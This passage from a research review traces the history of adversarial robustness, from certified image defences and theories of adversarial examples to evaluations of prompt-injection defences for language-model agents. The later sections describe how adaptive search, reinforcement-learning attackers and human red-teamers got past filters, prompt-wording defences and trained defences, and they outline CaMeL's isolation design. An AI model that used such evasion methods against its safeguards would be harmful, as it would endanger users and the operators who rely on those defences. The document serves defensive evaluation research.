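
The radius measures the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value, where values run from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.64 covers an attack that changes a single value by 163 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by about 3 steps each. Covering every attack within the standard budget of 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74.

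### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least a chosen size. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported 49% on ImageNet for a radius of 0.5. Over the next three years, specialised training raised the best figure to 57%.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues then reached 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) without training anything. Earlier teams had trained special classifiers because ordinary ones do badly on noisy pictures. But diffusion models learn to generate pictures by removing noise, so this team used an existing diffusion model to clean each noisy copy before passing it to an existing classifier. Carlini had previewed this comparison in his 2022 talk on the crisis in the field.

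A single advance from outside robustness research thus improved certified robustness more than three years of specialised work on certificates had. Diffusion models also generated the training images behind the recent gains in adversarial training. Robustness researchers deserve part of the credit in both cases, because adversarial training and randomised smoothing made it possible to use better image generators to build more robust classifiers.

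The 71% applies only to very small changes. An ImageNet picture at the usual size has 150,528 values, and a change with an overall size of 0.5 alters each of them by only a third of a brightness step if it is spread evenly. An attacker who changes every value by the usual 4 steps makes a change about twelve times as large. Because the two attackers have different limits, the 71% can't be compared directly with the 62.3% measured with AutoAttack for a robust ImageNet network. According to Huang and colleagues, certified defences are often either slow to run or less robust under actual attack than adversarially trained networks.

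### What is a certificate worth?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security". Their main point is that a certificate shows how much a picture can change before the classifier's answer might change, but does not show that the answer is right. If an attacker has already altered a picture of a cat so that the classifier labels it a dog, the altered picture can have its own certificate, which guarantees that further small changes will not change the wrong label.

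A classifier could ignore its input and always favour the same category with a probability of 0.75. Every picture would get a robustness certificate, although most of the answers would be wrong.

This is a strong objection to relying on the certificate for a single picture when the model is in use and nobody knows the true label. It is a much weaker objection to certified accuracy, which counts only correct answers. The constant classifier would score 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common categories. A certified accuracy of 71% means that, for 71% of the test pictures, the model answers correctly and no attack within the limit could change its answer, apart from a small chance of sampling error. A new attack can't lower that number. An operator can expect similar protection only if the real inputs resemble the test pictures and real attackers keep within the limit.

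Attackers may well make changes that a certificate doesn't cover. Cullen and colleagues point out that many certificates are too small to rule out even imperceptible changes, and that certificates for small numerical changes are unlikely to cover a rotated or shifted picture. A certificate for one measure of distance may also give little protection under another. For example, the certificate with a radius of 0.64 may give little protection under the 8/255 rule.

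They also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing where no adversarial example exists, and recommend revealing them only to trusted users. This restriction matters most against attackers who can't see inside the model, because someone with white-box access could calculate the certificates anyway.

Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but think the word "guarantee" could lead companies to neglect other precautions. They offer no evidence that companies have done so, and call for research on how users understand such claims. They also want researchers to publish comparable figures for computing time and memory, because the annual competition that compares methods which track ranges of values through a network leaves out randomised smoothing.

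## Whether researchers better understand why adversarial examples exist

Robust accuracy can rise without anyone knowing why classifiers are fragile. Researchers initially speculated that the cause was the extreme irregularity of deep networks, which suggested that adversarial examples might sit in tiny pockets scattered among the possible images. They have since proposed several better explanations. An explanation deserves more credit if it predicted something that nobody had yet measured, as Lakatos's criterion requires.

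### Small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* turned the early speculation around in 2014 and argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one has 3,072 weights for a CIFAR-10 picture, each of size 0.01 and some of them negative. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who moves each of them by the usual 8/255 in the direction that raises the score shifts it by

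ε × m × n = 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. Each value contributes only about 0.0003. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by less than 0.02. With twice as many input values, the attacker could shift the score twice as far without changing any single value more.

If deep networks behave roughly this way, an attacker should need to calculate the slope only once. The one-step attack in the 2014 paper made a deep network misread 89.4% of MNIST digits by changing each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1. The account also implies that training on random noise should hardly help, because noise rarely lines up with the weights. Networks trained on noise still misread 86% to 90% of the attacked digits, compared with 17.9% after adversarial training.

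The linear account could also explain why attacks transfer. Networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so they should make the same mistakes. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The deep network and a much less linear kind of network did so 54.3% of the time.

Later tests counted against the strict version of the linear account. A modern network is made of many linear pieces, and the account seemed to require that a picture and its attacked version share a piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the one-step attack crosses more pieces than a random change does, and concluded that this falsifies the account's basic assumption. That seems too strong, because neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes, and small changes would then still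 add up. More importantly, the account doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns nobody can see.

### Is the number of pixels to blame?

In another group of explanations, adversarial examples result from the high dimension of the inputs, whatever the classifier. Suppose each input has 3,072 values that follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong. Whatever shape the region of errors has, at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 of it. That is only about 4% of a typical input's distance from the centre, which is about 55. With only two values, a typical input would be little more than 1 from the centre, so a change of 2.33 would be very large by comparison.

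This predicts that vulnerability grows with the number of input values, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experimental evidence of this effect, including for attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer. But real pictures don't fill the space of possible inputs evenly. CIFAR-10 pictures have always had 3,072 values, yet the best robust accuracy on them has risen from 44% to about 75%, so dimension alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a classifier has to be.

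Salvatore and colleagues also attribute adversarial examples to dimension, but they mean the dimension of the set of images a network accepts as, say, a cat. They argue that a simpler idea, that networks fail only on pictures unlike any natural one, can't be the full explanation, because other researchers have found adversarial examples within the range of natural pictures too.

### Useful patterns that people can't see

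*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes a reason why training produces such weights. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label. Some of these patterns, such as ears or a tail, survive small changes to the picture. Others are real regularities in the data, but so faint that an attacker can reverse them without a person noticing. For two categories labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a pattern f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robust if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each picture x. The paper calls a pattern "non-robust" if it is useful but not robust.

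Their main experiment tested whether such patterns are enough to learn from:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. They attacked each training picture so that this classifier would see a different category. A picture of a dog still looked like a dog to a person, but the classifier saw a cat.
3. They labelled the picture with the category the classifier now saw, so to a person the whole training set looked mislabelled.
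4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone, and tested it on ordinary pictures with the right labels.

If adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of one network, the new network should have learned nothing of use. Instead it did far better than guessing, which would score about 10% on CIFAR-10:

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
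|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, right labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked pictures, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked pictures, wrong labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the hardest test because the fixed rule gives every dog the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible dog would therefore mislabel every ordinary dog in the test set.

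Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training pictures to contain mainly the patterns that an adversarially trained network uses. A network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way, without attacks, was substantially robust. The weakness therefore comes partly from the data, not only from the training method.

The account also predicts when attacks will transfer from one network to another. Network designs that learn more from the mislabelled set presumably pick up more of the original network's fragile patterns, so attacks on that network should fool them more often. Results across five designs matched this prediction.

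### How critics narrowed the claim

The online journal Distill published several replies in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that an attack that pushes an image towards the label "cat" may also slightly strengthen the visible signs of a cat. With random labels, no other visible pattern in the training set consistently contradicts this faint hint. Goh trained a simple classifier that could use only robust patterns, and it scored 23.5%, so the random-label result is partly due to robust patterns. On the set whose labels followed a fixed rule, the same method scored 6.81%, worse than guessing. Goh concluded that the result of this stronger test holds.

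Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that another kind of adversarial example exists. His attack made one network misclassify a picture while ten others still classified it correctly. It succeeded 98.6% of the time on its target but only 0.8% on a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment, a new network trained on these pictures classified only 2.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 23.7% when the training pictures came from a standard attack. His attack had exploited quirks of a single network, and another network could learn nothing from them.

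In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Eric Wallace suggested instead that the experiment may be one case of a more general effect, in which one network's labels pass on what it has learned to a second network. A network can also learn from unaltered pictures that another network has labelled wrongly. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this is close to their own hypothesis, since the first network can pass on useful knowledge only if the patterns it relies on are useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned how useful these patterns are, given that researchers had extracted them from networks trained on labelled pictures.

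In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful patterns, or that the data alone is to blame. They also noted that Nakkiran's result fits their account of transfer, because the attacks from which a new network learned nothing were the ones that did not transfer. Standard attacks on image classifiers largely exploit patterns that really predict the label, so removing a network's quirks won't be enough to make it robust. This claim is narrower than the original paper's title, but it is well supported.

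### From a theorem to better training data

The best candidate for cumulative knowledge began with a theorem about how much data robustness requires. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied artificial data in which each category has a typical pattern obscured by noise. They proved that, whatever the training method, learning to classify such data robustly can take far more examples than learning to classify it when inputs are not adversarially altered.

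For example, suppose each input has 3,072 values, each averaging either +1 or −1 in one category, with all the signs reversed in the other. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 is added to every value. A classifier that uses a single labelled example as its estimate of these averages estimates each one poorly, but the errors mostly cancel out across the 3,072 values, so it is right more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each value by up to 0.5 can make the errors add up instead of cancelling, which cuts accuracy to about 6%. Averaging four labelled examples halves the errors in the estimate, and accuracy under the same attack is then above 99%.

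*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) built directly on the theorem. Using the same artificial data, Carmon and colleagues proved that the extra examples don't need human labels. They then had an ordinary classifier guess the labels of 500,000 additional photographs and used adversarial training on the enlarged set, which produced the most robust CIFAR-10 network of 2019. Here the theory came before the gain and guided the people who achieved it. The prediction that unlabelled pictures could close most of the gap was riskier than a prediction that more data would help, because more data helps with almost everything in machine learning.

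The link to synthetic data is looser, because the theorem inspired that work but doesn't explain why it succeeded. Gowal and colleagues (2021) cited the argument that robust training needs larger datasets as their reason for trying generated pictures, and better generators later raised the record further. But Schmidt's limit applies to every way of learning from a given set of examples, including first training an image generator on them, so a generator trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures can't get around it. The gain more likely shows that earlier networks hadn't learned all they could from those pictures.

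### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some of the cost would remain even with unlimited data. In their example, one strong cue gives the right answer with probability p, and a great many weak cues are each barely better than guessing but almost perfect together. The attacker can't reverse the strong cue but can push every weak cue slightly the wrong way. They proved that a classifier with ordinary accuracy 1 − δ then has a robust accuracy of at most

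δ × p / (1 − p)

If the strong cue is right 95% of the time, a classifier that is 99% accurate without an attack can be at most 19% accurate under attack (0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.19). A classifier that uses only the strong cue is 95% accurate in both cases.

The proof applies only when the robust cues are insufficient on their own. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar case in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds a fragile one. Photographs may be more like this case, at least when attacks can change the image only slightly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people recognised 96% of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that still showed something recognisable, so the visible cues seem to be nearly sufficient.

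The accuracy lost in making models robust has shrunk on CIFAR-10, which also suggests that much of the loss was avoidable. In the 2014 experiments on MNIST, adversarial training even slightly reduced errors on unaltered images, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Nobody has shown how much of the larger loss on harder datasets would remain with better data and training.

### Packing many features into few dimensions

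Since 2025, several researchers have looked for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks store information. A common image classifier represents each picture with 512 internal numbers but has to tell 1,000 categories apart. It can do this by giving each feature (a category, or a property such as fur) its own direction in the space of those numbers and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This works on ordinary pictures because few features are active at once.

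The overlap gives an attacker an opening. If a_i is how active feature i is and v_i is its direction, the network's reading for feature j is

a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j), summed over all the other features i

Suppose 20 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.5 adds 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for "cat", as much as fully activating the "cat" feature would. Small effects add up here as they do in the linear account, but the overlap also explains why seemingly irrelevant changes affect the answer.

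In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether packing many features into few internal numbers makes networks vulnerable. They used toy networks with 100 features and only 20 internal numbers to represent them. Networks that packed in more features were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training made networks pack in fewer. In a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could only measure packing indirectly and had no way to change it. More robust versions seemed to have less of it, but this doesn't show that packing made the others vulnerable.

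Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled the packing of features more closely. When their toy network had as many internal numbers as categories, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When it had fewer internal numbers, attacks worked, and their direction closely matched the one calculated from the network's weights. This match is weaker evidence than it seems because the toy network is linear, so an attack that follows the slope was bound to find roughly that direction.

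Their result on transfer is more informative. With some training data, a network can arrange its features in many ways, while other data forces nearly the same arrangement every time. Attacks transferred between separately trained networks 5% of the time with the first kind of data and 98% with the second, as the account predicts.

Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the final answer. When that layer had only two numbers to represent ten categories, the categories overlapped, which is known as superposition. The overlaps predicted how an attack would affect the other categories, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, the correlation fell to 0.16, but attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary. However, the clearest evidence for its role comes from the two-number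 network, which classified only 58.7% of ordinary pictures correctly and is too inaccurate for practical use.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect packing with the account of Ilyas and colleagues. In a toy dataset with 30 robust and 70 fragile features, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 fragile ones. The design almost guaranteed this, because fragile features had one-thirtieth the strength of robust ones and the attacker's budget was several times larger than any value a fragile feature could take. The result shows that the two accounts are compatible, but it provides little evidence about real networks.

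### How much is still unexplained?

Rando and colleagues write that the field has struggled "even to fully understand why these vulnerabilities exist", and cite works from 2006 and 2019. Taken literally, this is still true. Gorton and Lewis see no consensus on the basic mechanism, and Stevinson and colleagues say that no single explanation covers every case.

But these explanations have led to new results as well as accounting for old ones. Researchers can now build a training set that makes an ordinary network more robust, or an attack that fools one network and almost no others. They could do neither in 2013, when attacks that transferred between networks were still a puzzle. Nakkiran also inferred from the mislabelling experiment that someone could make a network confuse whole categories by invisibly altering the training pictures, even with every label left correct.

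The explanations also conflict less than their titles suggest. The linear account describes how small changes to an input add up, the fragile-pattern account explains why networks respond to those changes, and Schmidt's theorem explains why ordinary amounts of data may not be enough to prevent this. The sharpest disagreement is over the source of fragility. Ilyas and colleagues treat it as a property of a pattern in the data, whereas Stevinson and colleagues think the same pattern can be robust or fragile depending on how a network stores it. A network with ample room for every feature could test this, since it should be robust if packing features into limited space is the main cause. Attacks still succeeded at ten internal numbers, which suggests that packing in the last layer is not the main cause, though earlier layers may be packed too.

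Nobody can yet say how much each cause contributes in a real classifier, and apart from the use of extra data, the explanations have led to few better defences. The 2014 paper recommended building less linear networks, but the ones that resisted attack proved hard to train. Nearly all of this work also concerns tiny numerical changes, as critics of the field's choice of problem would expect. Engstrom and colleagues accept that such changes are a very small part of what a model should withstand.

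### Uses outside security

Some of this knowledge is useful even when there is no attacker. The 2014 paper reported that adversarial training made a network's weights more localised and easier to interpret. Later researchers found that the gradients of robust networks tend to highlight the parts of an image that matter to people, and that these networks' internal features more often correspond to recognisable concepts. The fragile-pattern account explains why. If a network relies on patterns people can't see, no explanation of it can be both faithful and understandable.

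Robust networks also help with style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. The method had worked with an older network, VGG, but failed with the newer ResNet, and nobody was sure why. Reiichiro Nakano found that it works much better with an adversarially trained ResNet. Engstrom and colleagues then found that VGG's early layers, which style transfer relies on, are almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet. The method failed when they used only VGG's later, less robust layers.

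## Whether the lessons carried over to language models

The move to language models after 2022 tested whether the field had learned anything lasting from its work on image defences. If it had, researchers should have avoided the same mistakes, or at least corrected them sooner. By 2020, nearly every team that proposed an image defence attacked it adaptively before publishing. But many of the teams that then built defences for language models went back to testing against fixed lists of known attacks.

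### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The fullest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Milad Nasr, Carlini and twelve colleagues released in October 2025. They attacked twelve well-known defences of four kinds. These included three that add wording to the model's prompt (for example, repeating the user's request after any outside text), three that train the model on examples of attacks, and four separate filters for detecting malicious text.

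The remaining two rely on a secret. DataSentinel prompts a model to repeat a hidden code word while ignoring the suspicious text, and treats the text as malicious if the model fails. MELON runs the task a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and flags an attack if the model still takes the same actions.

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues attacked all twelve defences with a simple loop that proposed attacks, scored the results and built on the most promising attempts. In the reinforcement-learning version, an attacking model had five tries per session, and training over many sessions adjusted its weights to favour whatever had worked. In the search version, a language model rewrote the best earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per case. More than 500 people also took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.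 The team used gradients against only one defence because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable.

Eight of the defences could be compared on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks for agents (language models that can use tools such as email). Some of the material the agent reads contains injected instructions. The table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack with the adaptive search. Every row uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro except Meta SecAlign, which is a specially trained model.

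| Defence | Kind | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt wording | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompt wording | 21% | 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
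| MELON | Secret | 0% | 89% |

The other four defences also failed. Attacks using reinforcement learning got past RPO, which searches for protective wording against jailbreaks, 98% of the time, and past Circuit Breakers, which trains the model against jailbreaks, 100% of the time. StruQ, which also trains the model, and DataSentinel failed in every case the team tried.

The fixed attack was a poor test even of whether a defence had any effect. It succeeded 30% of the time with no defence and 28% with Spotlighting, so Spotlighting hardly helped against a known attack. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even with no defence, while the search succeeded 75% of the time. Testing that model with only the fixed attack would therefore have given any defence a perfect score.

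Some of the defences offered partial resistance. Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, and the agent completed as many ordinary tasks as before. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search to succeed there too, but did not run one. PIGuard resisted best on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with the filter, compared with 74% without it.

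### People against automated search

The automated search and human participants both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them and people on 100%. This comparison favours people, because it counts a success if any one of up to several hundred participants succeeded, while the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, or about two more combinations than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

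This is still a large change from image classifiers, where simple programs find attacks that no person could. A defender who runs only automated attacks on a language model may miss attacks that an inventive person would find quickly.

Automated attacks have since improved. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) reported that attacks carried over from a public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. It found that a more capable automated attacker could still reliably divert models that had looked robust on such tests. The attacker's goals were harmless and unrelated to the user's task, so a model could not pass just by recognising that an action was dangerous. All the models tested became easier to divert as the attacker became more capable.

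The figure of less than 1% comes from attacks that people had written earlier, so it doesn't show that people would fail if they could adapt their attacks to the new models.

### Old mistakes on a new subject

Nasr and colleagues judge the adaptive evaluation of language-model defences to be "strictly worse" than evaluation in adversarial machine learning was a decade earlier. This slightly overrates the earlier work, since the designers of defensive distillation also relied on an attack that was older than their defence. But they ran that attack anew on each image against the defended network, whereas a list of known jailbreaks stays the same whatever the defence. The decline is much clearer when the comparison is with 2020.

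The individual failures were also familiar from earlier work. Training on a fixed set of attacks had already failed for image classifiers. Carlini and Wagner had shown in 2017 that an attacker can fool a classifier and its detector at the same time. DataSentinel resembles the honeypot defence that Carlini broke in 2020. MELON relies partly on keeping its hidden request secret from the attacker. On one model, the search's success rate rose from 76% to 95% when the attacking program was given the full design.

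Knowing the history was evidently not enough to produce a defence that would survive, since some of the designers had written the older papers. David Wagner, Carlini's co-author on the attack studies of 2016, 2017 and 2018, helped design both StruQ and Meta SecAlign. Kolter, who helped develop randomised smoothing, co-wrote Circuit Breakers. Chawin Sitawarin, another of StruQ's designers, was a main contributor to the study that broke it.

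### What other teams found

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had given the same warning seven months earlier in a smaller study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They attacked eight defences against injected instructions and succeeded more than half the time against each. Where a filter protected the agent, they optimised the attack both to make the agent follow the injected instructions and to make the filter classify the text as harmless. One filter caught 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adaptive ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

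Another filter flagged text that reads like gibberish, which automated attacks often produce. It caught 65% of ordinary automated attacks but only about 1% of those that Zhan and colleagues had optimised to read more naturally.

The study used two small models and 100 test cases, assumed that the attacker could see inside both the agent and the defence, and tested each defence only on its own. It also reported that its attacks succeeded more often against defended agents than the original attacks had against undefended ones, but this comparison changes both the attack and the defence. One agent obeyed 9% of plain injected instructions with no defence and more than 50% of optimised ones with a defence. The rate rose because the optimised attack was much stronger, not because the defences had weakened the agent.

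Four months after this warning, "Meta SecAlign" reported that the AgentDojo benchmark's fixed attack succeeded only 2% of the time.

Other groups have since repeated the basic finding. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences, including PromptGuard, PIGuard and DataSentinel. Their attack rewrites an injected instruction in ten styles, then adjusts it according to whether the defence blocked it or the model ignored it. It needs no access to the model's internals and bypassed many of the defences, even though a small language model did the rewriting. Jinyuan Jia, a co-author, had helped design DataSentinel.

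Geng and colleagues also describe a case that no defence of this kind may be able to stop. If a user asks a question and the attacker plants a false answer in the source, the injected task is the same as the user's task. The model is still doing what the user asked when it repeats the falsehood, so there is no foreign instruction to detect.

The gap in success rate between fixed and adaptive attacks can be smaller than Nasr and colleagues found. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, averaged over several defences on one small model, the highest attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a second small model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Testing with fixed attacks again overstated how well the defences worked, but by an amount that depends on the model and the strength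 of the adaptive attack.

### Is the problem harder, or were researchers careless?

Rando and colleagues suggest that language models made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate, a kinder explanation than carelessness. They examine six cases: jailbreaks, prompt injection, models meant to stay safe even if an attacker retrains them, poisoned training data, membership inference and unlearning.

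Jailbreaks show all three difficulties. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. To judge whether a jailbreak had worked, early studies searched answers for particular phrases, and many later scoring programs counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, even if it was harmless. It also isn't always clear what counts as an attack, since a user who pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it learns nothing new.

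An automated attack also needs a score to optimise. Attacks on image models use the loss, which measures exactly what the attacker wants. For jailbreaks, researchers often use the probability that the model's answer will begin by agreeing to the request, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is harmful. Swapping words to raise that probability is so inefficient that it is close to random search.

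Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. With language models, the main added difficulty is in defining and evaluating these attacks. With CIFAR-10, researchers could check an attack by training one network with a given picture and another without it, but retraining a large language model for each check costs far too much. Membership is also harder to define, because a model may be able to describe the plot of a Harry Potter novel after training on reviews and encyclopedia articles but not the book itself.

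Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers have to collect texts that they assume were not in it. If those texts are newer than the training data, an attack can score well just by detecting their age. One image detector from 2017 succeeded in much the same way, by relying on the borders of MNIST digits.

Unlearning a whole subject creates a conflict that removing a single training example didn't, because a developer may want to remove a model's knowledge of biological weapons but keep its extensive knowledge of viruses. Even if the model stops producing the information about weapons, someone may still recover it by retraining the model or asking in another way.

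Testing whether a model resists retraining requires an even larger search, because the evaluator has to search over the model's weights, and there are often a thousand times as many weights as numbers in an input. Studying poisoned data is even more expensive, because a proper study needs a clean model for comparison, and training one can cost millions of dollars.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) illustrates the evaluation problem. In the study, an automated attacker tried to extract three secrets from a model's instructions. Five defences that relied on the model failed after 39 to 277 rounds of ten attacks each. A filter in ordinary program code, which blocked any answer containing text from the instructions, had no leaks in 15,000 attacks, whether used alone or with other defences.

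But the scoring program also looked for exact text from the instructions. An answer that gave a secret in disguised form could have passed the filter and would not have counted as a leak, so the perfect score is largely a result of how the researchers scored leaks. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences. Their results also don't quite support the claim that every defence relying on the model broke. When they combined all the defences except the output filter, 5,000 attacks extracted fragments but none of the secrets.

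These difficulties are real, but they are a better excuse for weak tests of jailbreak defences than for static tests of prompt-injection defences. An injected instruction usually has a definite aim, such as sending an email, and a program can check whether the agent sent it. Rando and colleagues themselves accept that the success of prompt injections can often be measured directly.

The attack also did not always need many queries. When the search in *The Attacker Moves Second* defeated Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of 14 queries. By comparison, the best-known gradient attack on language models uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to find one short string. A defender with a good language model and a few days could have tried a similar search, although perhaps not in early 2024, when Spotlighting came out and the available models were weaker.

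Defenders of language models have mostly lacked an equivalent of AutoAttack, a strong standard test that anyone can run. According to Kurakin and colleagues, most people who build adaptive attackers don't release their code or attacking models because criminals could misuse them. The only openly available attacker whose results can be reproduced had very low success even against the previous generation of models. Publishing attacks on image classifiers carried no such risk, so the remedy that worked best for them is harder to apply to language models.

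Researchers on language models therefore repeated the old mistakes, as both the pessimists and the critics of the field's rewards would expect. But they seem to be correcting them faster, as the optimists would expect. After adversarial examples were discovered in deep networks, it took seven years for nearly all image defenders to try adaptive attacks. Researchers named prompt injection in 2022. By May 2025 Google was testing its own defences against it with adaptive attacks, and in April 2026 Geng and colleagues built an adaptive attack into a public testing platform. A count like the one Tramèr and colleagues made for image defences would show whether most new defence papers now use such attacks.

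### Limiting what an injected instruction can do

All twelve of those defences try to stop a model from complying with an attack, or to detect the attack first. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) instead assume that some injected instructions will get through, and their system, CaMeL, limits what those instructions can do.

CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a summary of Tuesday's meeting notes:

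1. A planning model sees only the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and emails the summary to Bob.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and labels them as untrusted.
3. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can only return text, which the interpreter also labels as untrusted.
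4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy, for example to see whether Bob is allowed to read this information.

If an attacker hides in the notes an instruction to forward every file to a stranger, the instruction may completely mislead the second model, but that model can't forward anything. The planning model never receives the notes, and the program it wrote has no step for forwarding files.

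The guarantee has the same form as a certified defence for images, because it covers every possible attack text. If u is the user's request, x is whatever untrusted text the agent reads, and P(u) is the program that the planner writes, then

actions(u, x) ∈ paths(P(u)) for every x

where the paths are the sequences of actions that the program allows. The attacker controls x, but P doesn't depend on x. Untrusted text can influence which of the program's existing branches the agent takes, but can't add a new one.

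The attacker may still change the values that the program uses. The summary could be false, or, if the user had asked the agent to email whoever the notes name as chair, the attacker could substitute a different address. The labels and policies are meant for such cases. For example, a policy can forbid sending private information to an address that came from untrusted text.

Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL and similar systems because the right actions in most of their scenarios don't depend on the untrusted text, so their attacks were bound to fail. Five of the team had helped to write the CaMeL paper, which makes an outside check more important than usual. The team also warned that such defences suit a limited range of tasks and noticeably reduce how much an agent can do.

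### What the guarantee costs

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, trying each task three times. With the policy checks off, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 attempts using one model and 34 using another, but with the checks on it completed only 18 using either model. Many tasks became impossible because they require the agent to act on untrusted information, such as paying a bill that arrives as a file. Sixteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but a loss of nearly half is substantial.

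CaMeL's checks blocked every attack in the runs that finished. Without them, attacks succeeded in only 5 of 622 finished runs, so nearly all the protection on this benchmark came from separating the planner from the untrusted text. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the planner's program would never contain the action the attacker needed. However, the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and someone designing attacks against CaMeL would concentrate on the other 47 combinations.

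The separation also makes tasks harder to complete, because the planner has to write code for handling information it hasn't seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this on a benchmark where several agents work together on industrial tasks. With no policy checks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest. If that pattern continues, the drop will shrink as models get better at planning, whereas better models have not made filters and prompt wording safe.

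### Later tests of CaMeL

Garby and colleagues showed that CaMeL's tracking of secret information has gaps. The interpreter labels a variable when the program changes it, but a variable that the program leaves unchanged can also reveal a secret. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop that the tracking doesn't cover, so an attacker could learn a secret one small piece at a time.

They then built a replacement whose rules for tracking information come with a computer-checked proof. An agent that used it resisted attacks in all but 2 of 1,296 runs, and completed about as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had changed the file. The agent followed the user's request exactly, so tracking where information came from could have helped only by preventing the agent from acting on any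 such file.

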